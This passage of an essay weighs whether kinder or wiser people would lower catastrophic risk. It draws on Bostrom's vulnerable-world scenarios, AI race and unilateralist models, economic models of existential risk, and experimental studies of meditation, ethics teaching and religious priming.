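In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear first strike is safe for whichever side launches it, which gives each superpower a strong reason to attack first. He thinks peaceable attitudes would help much more in this case. The situation would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few states would be difficult, but easier than persuading nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

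Sotos's formula supports this. If two governments can each destroy civilization (E = 2), a 90 percent fall in the yearly probability that each does so (P) raises the median lifetime from 350 years to 3,500, and only those two governments have to change. Finland and Sweden, however, have stayed friendly through many changes of government. This answers Jervis's worry that leaders can't bind their successors, but it also means that the two societies are friendly, not just their leaders. Bostrom doesn't explain how two hostile powers would develop this kind of friendliness.

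Type-2b vulnerabilities arise when many people each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. Suppose the gain must reach 1 percent before half the world gives in. If greater altruism raised that threshold to 2 percent, it would prevent disaster only when the gain was between 1 and 2 percent. Smaller gains would have tempted too few people anyway, and larger ones would still tempt enough. If the gain were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 percent of income, doubling the threshold would help in 10 percent of cases. The calculation is the same as for halving the residual.

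Bostrom's example may make altruism look weaker than it is, for two reasons. First, the example has a sharp threshold. Overfishing and carbon emissions usually don't, so partial restraint still helps. Second, people in the example decide individually. Someone who would not give up 2 percent of their income while everyone else carried on as before might still vote for a law that made everyone give it up. Einstein and King expected moral growth to work through institutions in this way. Even then, Nielsen would not rely on altruism alone, and suggests taxing dangerous technologies so that self-interest also favours safety.

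### Closer surveillance or fewer enemies

Bostrom concludes that changing preferences could support other measures but would give very partial protection at best, unless someone re-engineered human nature worldwide. General protection would require two things the world lacks: policing that can stop almost any individual or small group, and global governance that can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.

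To show what such policing might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings, and officers step in if they see someone preparing an attack. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges that a despot could use it to crush opposition, and he doesn't say whether, on balance, the world should build it.

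The surveillance system would reduce the number of people able to carry out an attack without improving anyone's motives, so it belongs with the safeguards claim. But it would give its operators enormous power, so their character would matter a great deal. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, much as Madison divided power among branches of government. He also warns that surveillance at home does little to prevent conflict between states and may make it worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that controlled their own populations well.

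The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who, together with Rakić, argued for voluntary moral bioenhancement, thinks more can be done about motives. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed set of people and asks what experiences bring someone into it. He takes one answer from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of the residual, and he calls this the Ye Wenjie effect.

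If he is right, mass surveillance could create some of the enemies it is supposed to catch. He therefore wants governments to limit the spread of totalitarianism and deradicalise people who might otherwise join the residual. He also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so they can avoid the most dangerous ones. He presents these ideas as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that they may not be enough.

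A novel can suggest how someone might come to hate humanity, but it can't show how often this happens, and Ćirković gives no estimate. His warning matters less the better the surveillance works. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be destroyers and the police stop 90 percent of them, so that 100 get through. If life under surveillance increased their number tenfold, 1,000 would get through, as many as with no surveillance at all. If the police stopped 99.9 percent, the number of destroyers would have to grow a thousandfold to cancel the benefit. The warning is therefore strongest for partly effective surveillance, which a government would have for years while it built the complete system.

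Bostrom's estimate implies that deradicalising half the residual might barely reduce the risk. Ćirković partly answers this by arguing that even a Type-1 attack probably takes several people working together. If an attack needs a team of five, and each member has an even chance of being persuaded to drop out, only one team in 32 stays complete. Deradicalisation would then reduce the risk far more than Bostrom's estimate suggests, at least until the remaining people found new partners. This added benefit would not apply to a technology that one person can use alone.

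### What survivors on other planets could show

Some writers argue that any extraterrestrial civilization much older than ours has long had the power to destroy itself, so it must have become peaceable, and that humanity will have to do the same. Guillermo Lemarchand makes this argument most forcefully. In *Speculations on the First Contact*, he calls the combination of superior technology and inferior morals "dynamically unstable" and holds that every civilization that has survived its "technological adolescence" must have developed ethical rules. He expects the survivors to follow what he calls *Lex Galactica*, a principle based on Kant's ethics that would forbid them to give dangerous knowledge to less mature societies. Allen Tough is a little more cautious in *An Extraordinary Event*, writing that some civilizations presumably fail but that "surely others learn to cope".

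Carl Sagan and the astronomer William Newman used a similar idea in 1983 to answer the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that a civilization that kept founding colonies could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age, yet nobody has found any sign of one. According to a forum post, *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, Sagan and Newman argued that a wise and cautious civilization would never build probes that copy themselves, because the probes might turn on their makers. The scientist and novelist David Brin writes in *Xenology* that they also expected truly advanced cultures to keep their populations from growing. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Brin says that Sagan had political and moral motives for predicting that aggressive species would destroy themselves, and that the prediction also helped him explain the lack of evidence for other civilizations.

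Two later explanations of the silence resemble this one but support the maturity claim less than they seem to. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum propose that civilizations can't sustain exponential growth, so they either grow slowly or collapse. A slow-growing civilization could still be cruel or warlike. They also say that the silence makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that humanity must develop sustainably to avoid collapse, since fast growth might, for example, be safe until a civilization has filled its solar system. In 2022 Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed that civilizations either burn out or recognise the danger and deliberately choose stability over growth. This comes closer to the maturity claim because the survivors have to understand themselves and accept limits. But a society could accept limits on growth and still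 have rulers who treat people badly.

In Sotos's model, survival alone would not show that a civilization had become peaceable, because it might only have been lucky. If a thousand civilizations each had a median lifetime of 350 years, about one would still exist after 3,500 years, even if its people were no wiser than the rest. Sagan allowed for luck in a passage from *Pale Blue Dot*, reproduced on the quotation page *Fermi paradox*, which describes the civilizations that perish as "not so lucky or so prudent" as the others. But luck can't explain very long survival. After 80 times the median, here 28,000 years, only one civilization in 10^24 would be left. A civilization that had had advanced technology for a million years would therefore almost certainly have had a very small E × P.

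However, the product can also be small because E is small. E would be 1 if one ruler or machine controlled everything dangerous, and 0 if the society stagnated before inventing such technology, or lost it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, notes that horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. They have lasted without moral restraint because they have never been able to destroy themselves.

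Suppose someone thinks a young civilization has a 10 percent chance of becoming peaceable, a 10 percent chance of coming under central control and a 10 percent chance of stagnating. Any of these would let it last a million years, and in the remaining 70 percent it dies out sooner. If this person learns that a civilization has lasted a million years, they should raise the chance that it became peaceable from 10 percent to about 33 percent. The civilization's survival is therefore evidence for the maturity claim, but it is equally strong evidence for central control and stagnation.

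An observer could tell them apart only by learning E or P separately. Sotos hopes biochemists could estimate E from what kinds of life are possible and how vulnerable they are, and then deduce P. But E also depends on whom a society allows near its dangerous technology, which biochemistry can't reveal. Nielsen doubts that terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" would have a clear meaning for life very different from ours.

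All of this assumes there is a survivor to study, and astronomers have found none. They would equally expect to find none if survivors were peaceable and stayed at home, if civilizations hardly ever arose, or if all of them destroyed themselves.

Peaceable restraint can also explain the silence only if almost every surviving civilization stays at home. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes Brin's principle that alien species will not all act alike, so a single species sending out probes would be enough to fill the galaxy with them. If each of 1,000 surviving civilizations independently had a 99 percent chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. The sustainability explanation has a similar difficulty. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues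 that limits on growth may not be enough to explain the silence if they apply to only some civilizations, and only before those civilizations begin to settle other stars.

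## Models of races, lone decisions and spending on safety

Sotos's formula takes the probability that an actor will cause a catastrophe as an input. In other models, that probability depends on what the actors want, what they know and who else is acting, so these models can show how much a change in the actors' motives would reduce the risk.

### A race in which precautions cost time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

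The model represents values as enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds danger, at a cost of 0.01/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

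s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

In a race between two teams with µ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by rising from the lowest capability to the highest. With no enmity, the risk of disaster is zero because neither team has a reason to hurry. With full enmity, each team chooses a safety level s of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises s to 1 and removes the risk. But if skipping precautions gives a larger advantage relative to capability, so that µ is only 0.1, the same halving lowers the risk only from 95 percent to 90 percent.

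Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product. Four bitter rivals with µ = 1 face a 75 percent risk. Either merging them into two teams or halving their enmity would lower the risk to 50 percent.

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in this model. If each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The formulas give these risks for two teams with µ = 1:

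| Enmity | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 33% | Close to 0% |

Friendlier feelings help least in the middle column. The teams' scores there are so close together that a team can overtake many possible rivals by cutting its precautions very slightly, so even a weak desire to win leads it to take risks.

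The conclusion that information does harm depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which luck also matters. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. The effect of hostility can also depend on who is ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deploying risky technology, a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

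Enmity can fall without the teams liking each other any better, because it also depends on how bad they think a disaster would be. If a company values winning at 100 units, and both a rival's win and a disaster at 0, its enmity is 1. If its directors start to count the deaths of everyone else and value a disaster at −900, the gap between winning and losing is still 100, but the gap between winning and a disaster is 1,000, so enmity falls to 0.1. In the table, that lowers the risk from 67 percent to 39 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 10 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities. This supports the maturity claim, though the figures assume that both teams change and that each knows how dangerous its shortcuts are.

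A race can be dangerous without any hostility between the competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI would leave them worse off on average. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was competing, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. If one firm can convincingly commit itself to going slowly, the others slow down too, whereas a private resolution to be careful would make that firm safer without slowing the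 others.

### Twenty well-meaning governments

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered actors who, unlike the teams in a race, care only about the common good. They found that such actors will still take harmful steps too often if any one of them can act alone and each relies on its own judgement. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

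In one of their examples, 20 countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth expects the benefits to exceed the costs, so it goes ahead, and the temperature drops by almost 1°C for everybody. Suppose the release really is harmful, and each country has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 percent, so there is a 64 percent chance that someone acts. With N actors who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the formula is:

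chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This has the same form as Sotos's formula, but here p measures only error. Making the governments kinder wouldn't lower p, since they already mean well. Better judgement would, but the improvement would have to be large. Halving each country's error rate to 2.5 percent still leaves a 40 percent chance that someone acts. Getting that chance down to 5 percent would require an error rate of about 0.26 percent per country, roughly one-twentieth of the original rate.

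The person who acts alone may be unusually conscientious. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an immensely powerful explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he changed his mind and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that his disclosure started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat.

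Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it. One is to share evidence and reasoning, unless the evidence is itself dangerous. Another is for people to distrust their own optimism. Someone who is the only person in favour of an action has probably overestimated its value, and should demand a larger expected benefit before going ahead. In one worked case, which measures estimates in units of the typical error, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four for at least 1.

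The third way is to let the group decide while keeping one's own opinion, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". If the 20 countries hold a majority vote, at least 11 have to make the mistake before the release goes ahead, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. A vote among countries with ordinary judgement is therefore far safer than letting countries with excellent judgement each decide alone. This assumes that the countries' errors are independent. If all 20 relied on the same faulty study, a vote wouldn't help.

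But deference is also a virtue, because a government that is sure the others are wrong must choose to hold back even if nobody can force it to. If five of the 20 ignored the vote and followed their own judgement, there would again be a 23 percent chance of a release. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't communicate should imagine how a vote would go and respect the result. Whether they do so depends on their character alone. Unlike the apocalyptic residual, these people mean well, so they might be persuaded. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who allow properly for their own fallibility largely escape the curse. But they would need to know roughly how many others could act, and rivals working in secret wouldn't know that.

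Requiring unanimity restrains reckless projects, but it also obstructs the treaties meant to prevent them. If 20 governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one blocks it.

One objection is that progress has often depended on people who defied the group. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They admit that universal conformity might not have made history go better, a point that a later essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, develops. But they reply that people may remember the successes more readily than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent thought so strongly that some extra defiance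 did good. The past is also a poor guide to technologies that, as Tegmark warned, may not allow a second attempt.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Races and lone decisions don't explain why a society would ever start spending more on safety. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to become wiser. They borrow it from the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. Their equation for the yearly risk of existential catastrophe, δ, is:

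δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume, and x is the share of that maximum it does consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by doing without dangerous products. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger, the exponent α determines how fast technology adds to it, and β determines how much sacrifices reduce it. In the main example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the danger, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the danger.

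Whether a society would want to do this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. With γ at 1.5, as in the example, if people become four times as rich but no more patient or compassionate, giving up 1 percent of their consumption hurts half as much. They also have better lives to lose. If they started at four times the income at which life is barely worth living, the two effects together make them willing to sacrifice about three times as large a share of their income for the same reduction in risk.

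The resulting risk curve rises and then falls. Early on, people are poor and accept dangerous technologies as they arrive. In the example, which starts in 1949, the risk reaches 0.1 percent a year by 2024 and peaks at just under 0.2 percent around 2049. It eventually falls by 0.4 percent of its value each year, while consumption still grows by 0.8 percent. At that pace the risk takes about 170 years to halve, much slower than the sudden drop in Thorstad's table. But because it never stops falling, the total risk stays limited, and the chance of lasting survival from 2024 onward is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the dates aren't forecasts, but they think the curve gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils.

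The result needs several conditions:

- β must be greater than α, so that a society can reduce its risk without consuming less and less.
- γ must be greater than 1. Otherwise the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe is certain sooner or later.
- Technology must keep improving fast enough, because a society that stops growing at a dangerous level stays in danger.
- Governments must choose the best balance between consumption and safety, at least by the standards of people who care much more about the present than the future.

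Values enter the model through the discount rate, which measures how much less people care about the future than the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that greater wealth affects safety policy much as greater patience does. With the example's numbers, however, halving the discount rate would in the long run cut the yearly risk by about 43 percent, while doubling the level of technology would cut it by only 13 percent. Growth at 2 percent a year would take about 140 years to reduce the risk as much as halving the discount rate. Patience therefore matters much more than the model's emphasis on wealth suggests, but it can't save a society if β is too small.

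The condition on γ is also partly about values, because it requires people who already have a lot to care much less about having more. This is a mild form of the acceptance of limits that religious traditions teach. Economists usually estimate that γ is above 1, so ordinary people may already be moderate enough to meet the condition.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, controversially, that faster growth usually makes lasting survival more likely, because it shortens the dangerous period. This applies best to dangers that a technology poses for as long as it exists. If the danger comes from each new invention, as in Bostrom's urn, speeding up may make no difference or do harm, and stopping altogether would be safest. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

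### Whether money can buy enough safety

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he rejects it in *High risk, low reward*. His objection is to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which the danger rises with the amount people consume. He says this fits climate change, but that the worst risks, such as engineered viruses and rogue AI, come from technology itself. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the equation above, because technology now raises the danger directly.

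His second objection still applies. Spending more on safety may not reduce the danger, and safety technology can be dangerous too. Stockpiling food would help people survive an asteroid impact, but full protection requires the ability to deflect asteroids, which could also be used to push one toward the Earth. Ord and others therefore think that research into deflection would be a mistake. Setting β > α in the model means assuming that protection will remain affordable however powerful technology becomes. Nobody has shown that this is true of engineered viruses or superintelligent AI.

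Thorstad also doubts that governments will choose anything near the best policy, since safety is a global public good and each country would rather let others pay. If a country with 4 percent of the world's people counts only the benefits to its own citizens, it will pay for a safety measure only when the worldwide benefit is at least 25 times the cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that bad enough policy could overturn their result. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the fall in risk may never come if countries fail to coordinate, or if AI systems with the wrong values become entrenched first. Wealth makes people willing to pay for safety, but they still need institutions that can collect the money and restrain those who refuse to contribute.

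### What selfish people would pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how far actual spending is from the best policy. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its economic output to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade.

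Jones then uses the value that US policymakers put on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending 5 percent of output a year if the spending is effective. In most of the cases he models, at least 1 percent a year is worth spending even if people place no value on future generations.

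Concern for descendants raises the amount worth spending. According to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's blog post about the paper, two of Jones's selfish cases justify spending 5.9 and 8.3 percent of output, and a case that counts future generations justifies 29.5 percent. Current spending is far below even the selfish figures. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly 0.0001 percent of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out regulation costs and much work that also protects against smaller disasters. A figure a thousand times higher would still be only 0.1 percent of output.

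Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the cost-benefit analysis governments use for other policies already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, even without special concern for the distant future. If they and Jones are right, much of the underspending comes from failing to act on self-interest. Governments could correct that without becoming more altruistic, but they would need more foresight, which defenders of the maturity claim count as part of wisdom. The estimates assume that money can reduce the risk substantially, and nobody knows how much safety 1 percent of output would buy.

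In all three models, how much people's attitudes matter depends on the situation they are in. In the two-team race, halving enmity removes the whole risk when neither team knows its own or the other's capabilities, but only a sixth of it when each knows its own. Halving the error rate halves the danger from a single government, but with 20 governments it removes little more than a third. Greater patience brings lasting safety only if people can still afford protection as their technology becomes more powerful.

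## Experiments on training compassion and moral behaviour

Those models show how much a change in people's motives would help, but not whether anyone can change them. Experimenters have tested this on a small scale with meditation courses, ethics classes, drugs and reminders of God.

Researchers usually measure the difference from a comparison group in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people vary to begin with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If a course makes people 0.2 standard deviations more generous on average, a random graduate will be more generous than a random person who didn't take it about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the course had no effect.

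The result also depends on what the comparison group does. People in a passive control group wait, so trainees may do better only because they liked the teacher or expected to improve. An active control group takes another course, such as one on healthy living, which partly controls for these effects.

### Whether meditation makes people kinder

In *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults. Pooling the 16 trials that reported enough data, they found a correlation of 0.26 between meditating and prosocial feelings or behaviour, or roughly 0.5 standard deviations. Compassion and empathy rose, but there was no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or a sense of connection with others. In many of the compassion trials, participants were trained to feel kindly and then rated their own feelings of kindness,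 often toward themselves. Kreplin and colleagues rated 61 percent of the trials as weak and none as strong.

The reviewers also concluded that meditation increased compassion only in comparison with passive control groups. Their figures don't quite support this. The correlation was 0.37 against active controls and 0.36 against passive ones, so the estimated benefit was nearly the same. The result against active controls was not statistically significant because the estimate was much less precise, and the true value could have been anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.78. The review shows that there were few good trials, not that the benefit disappears in a fair comparison.

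Later reviews found similar or smaller effects. Berry, Hoerr and colleagues (2020), in *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?*, looked only at what people did, not what they felt. Across 3,100 people, mindfulness training (practice in attending to the present moment without judging it) had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The estimate was reliable for single sessions tested immediately afterwards, which is weak evidence of how people behave a month later. The training made people more willing to help someone in distress but not more generous in general. It also reduced prejudice and retaliation, an effect Kreplin and colleagues had not found. *Others in Mind* (2023) pooled 24 intervention studies and found an effect of 0.27, with signs that successful studies were more likely to be published. Courses with ethical teaching did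 no better than those without it.

Newer studies use active controls more often, which has made some benefits look less specific to meditation. In *Meditation training and non-native language training both reduce older adults loneliness* (2025), 18 months of meditation made older people less lonely, but so did foreign-language lessons. The pattern is less clear for Nonviolent Communication, a method of speaking about needs without blaming anyone. *A systematic review of quantitative studies testing Nonviolent Communication training interventions* (2026) found larger average effects against passive controls than against active ones on three of four outcomes, including empathy, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

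School trials come closest to testing the quotation about eight-year-olds, because whole classes take part whether or not the pupils are interested. *Adolescents do not benefit from universal school-based mindfulness interventions* (2024) reanalysed such trials and found no significant change in social behaviour or negative behaviour compared with either kind of control group. Pupils did become slightly less anxious than those in active control groups. The courses were short and the pupils were teenagers, so a lifelong practice begun at eight might do more, but these results give no reason to expect it to end violence.

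### Nine months of practice

The most thorough experiment so far is the ReSource Project, which the neuroscientist Tania Singer led at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. It separated three kinds of practice that most courses mix. One three-month module trained attention to the present moment and the body. Another trained care, gratitude and compassion, and a third trained people to observe their own thoughts and take other people's perspectives. Each module began with a three-day silent retreat and continued with a weekly two-hour class and daily practice through an app (*A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, 2025).

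Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, reported how training affected the participants' behaviour. Of 332 adults, 242 trained and 90 only took the tests. Most of the tests of altruism involved real money. People divided money with strangers, chose how much of €50 to give to charity, and played a maze game in which they could use up their own keys to open gates for someone else.

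Only the compassion module made people significantly more altruistic. Their altruism rose by 0.20 standard deviations, and by 0.30 relative to the untrained group. Practising perspective-taking had no significant effect on altruism, although wisdom researchers value the habit. It may still help governments read their rivals correctly, as Jervis hoped, but measures of generosity toward strangers can't show whether it does.

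This result is better than most in the field, but it has weaknesses. The untrained group was a passive control. One of the three training groups showed no significant rise in altruism over its nine months, even though it completed the compassion module. Böckler and colleagues called for a replication with a control group that took a different kind of course.

The researchers also tested whether people would spend their own money to punish an unfair player. People in every group became less willing to do this during the study, and none of the training changed that. Laws and treaties need people who will enforce them even when doing so hurts them, so a society that trained only compassion might not get better at keeping its agreements.

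After all three modules, participants rated themselves as more helpful and caring than before, but the changes in their self-ratings were almost unrelated to the changes in their behaviour (a correlation of −0.02). This is a reason to be cautious about studies that still rely on self-ratings. *Applied evolutionary psychology in moral education* (2026), a study of compassion training at a university, used mainly questionnaires and acknowledges that students in a moral education course may give answers that make them look good.

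### When practice feeds the self

Some people become less helpful after practising mindfulness. In *Minding Your Own Business?* (2021), Poulin, Ministero and colleagues compared people who see themselves mainly as independent with people who see themselves mainly through their relationships, or as interdependent. In the first experiment, 366 people did either a brief mindfulness exercise or a control exercise, then had a chance to help a charity. Mindfulness increased helping among the interdependent people and reduced it among the independent ones.

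That could have reflected some other difference between the two kinds of people, so in a second experiment the researchers first prompted 325 people to think of themselves as either independent or interdependent. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When “Om” Sounds Like “I’m”*, mindfulness then made the independent group 33 percent less likely to volunteer and the interdependent group 40 percent more likely. In the University at Buffalo's *Mindfulness can make you selfish* (2021), Poulin calls mindfulness a tool rather than a prescription. The mindfulness exercise took only minutes, so years of practice might have a different effect.

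*Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes* (Le Houcq Corbi, Koch and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer trial that also had an unwelcome result. The researchers assigned 82 young adults in Munich to 31 days of online training, 15 minutes a day, in either mindfulness or healthy living. Before and after the course, participants chose between money for themselves and real cuts in carbon emissions, which the researchers made by buying and destroying emission permits. The researchers had registered their prediction that mindfulness would make people favour the environment more, but it made them favour it less than the healthy-living group did. With only 82 people, the trial needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on its result.

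Many traditional teachers would not be surprised, since they consider attention without ethics the wrong kind of mindfulness. Kreplin and colleagues give the example of a sniper who is fully aware of his body, feelings and intentions as he pulls the trigger.

Practice can also make people think more highly of themselves. Jochen Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four. Both groups were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average, and to agree with grand statements about their own goodness, when questioned just after practice than when questioned without it. Roos Vonk and Anouk Visser (2021), in *An Exploration of Spiritual Superiority*, surveyed more than 3,700 people in three samples and found that those with spiritual training felt more superior to others on spiritual matters. This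 feeling was strongest among people trained in practices such as aura reading and weaker among those who had studied mindfulness. These surveys can't show whether the training makes people feel superior or attracts people who already do.

Neither set of researchers studied dangerous decisions. But someone whose training has convinced them of their moral insight may find it harder to defer to others, which could make the unilateralist's curse worse.

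### Ethics professors and their students

If moral reflection improves conduct, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed more than 500 professors in five US states about matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and answering students' emails, and compared some of the answers with the professors' actual behaviour. Ethicists behaved no better overall than other philosophers or professors in other fields.

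The ethicists held stricter views on some questions, including meat. About 60 percent of them thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the 33 percent of other philosophers. Schwitzgebel had found something similar in university libraries, where obscure ethics books that mostly specialists borrow were about 50 percent more likely to be missing than comparable philosophy books.

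Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most questions, but this time they reported eating less meat. Neither survey was an experiment, because the professors had chosen their fields rather than being randomly assigned to them. Ethics professors also spend their time analysing arguments, which is different from practising self-restraint.

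Schwitzgebel then ran a controlled experiment with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). In four large courses at a Californian university, 1,143 students read and discussed either an argument for vegetarianism or, as an active control, an argument for giving to charity. The researchers examined the campus dining-card records of 495 students. Before the class, 52 percent of the larger food purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 percent among students who had studied the ethics of meat and stayed at 52 percent in the control group.

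The same researchers later taught the argument to another 730 students. Again, students who had the lesson bought less meat afterwards, while purchases in a comparison group stayed constant. In a separate study, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a talk on how meat affects health and the climate, and the students were still buying less meat three years later (*Nature Food*, 2023).

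So moral and practical teaching can change behaviour, at least when it concerns one specific act and the canteen sells an alternative. The fall from 52 to 45 percent is a cut of about 13 percent, which is worthwhile if a harm builds up from many people's purchases, as carbon emissions do, even though most students carried on as before.

### Reminders of God

In *God Is Watching You* (2007), Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan tested whether thoughts of religion make people more generous. Fifty people unscrambled sentences, and for half of them the sentences included words such as "divine" and "sacred". Each then received $10 and could share it with a stranger. Those who had seen the religious words gave $4.22 on average, and the others gave $1.84. In a second experiment, words about courts, police and contracts increased giving about as much as words about God, so even at face value the results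 are as much evidence for the influence of institutions as for that of religion.

This result has not held up well. Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough (2015) repeated the experiment with 650 people, after publishing their plan in advance, and found that the religious words made no difference. A year later Shariff and colleagues pooled 93 studies of such reminders, which psychologists call religious priming, and reported an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, limited to people who were already religious. But a team led by Michiel van Elk had shown that whether an effect appears depends on how one corrects for unpublished failures, and that with one standard method no effect remains.

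These experiments test the effect of a brief religious reminder. Their failure doesn't show that decades of prayer or membership of a congregation leave people unchanged, and researchers can't randomly assign people to either.

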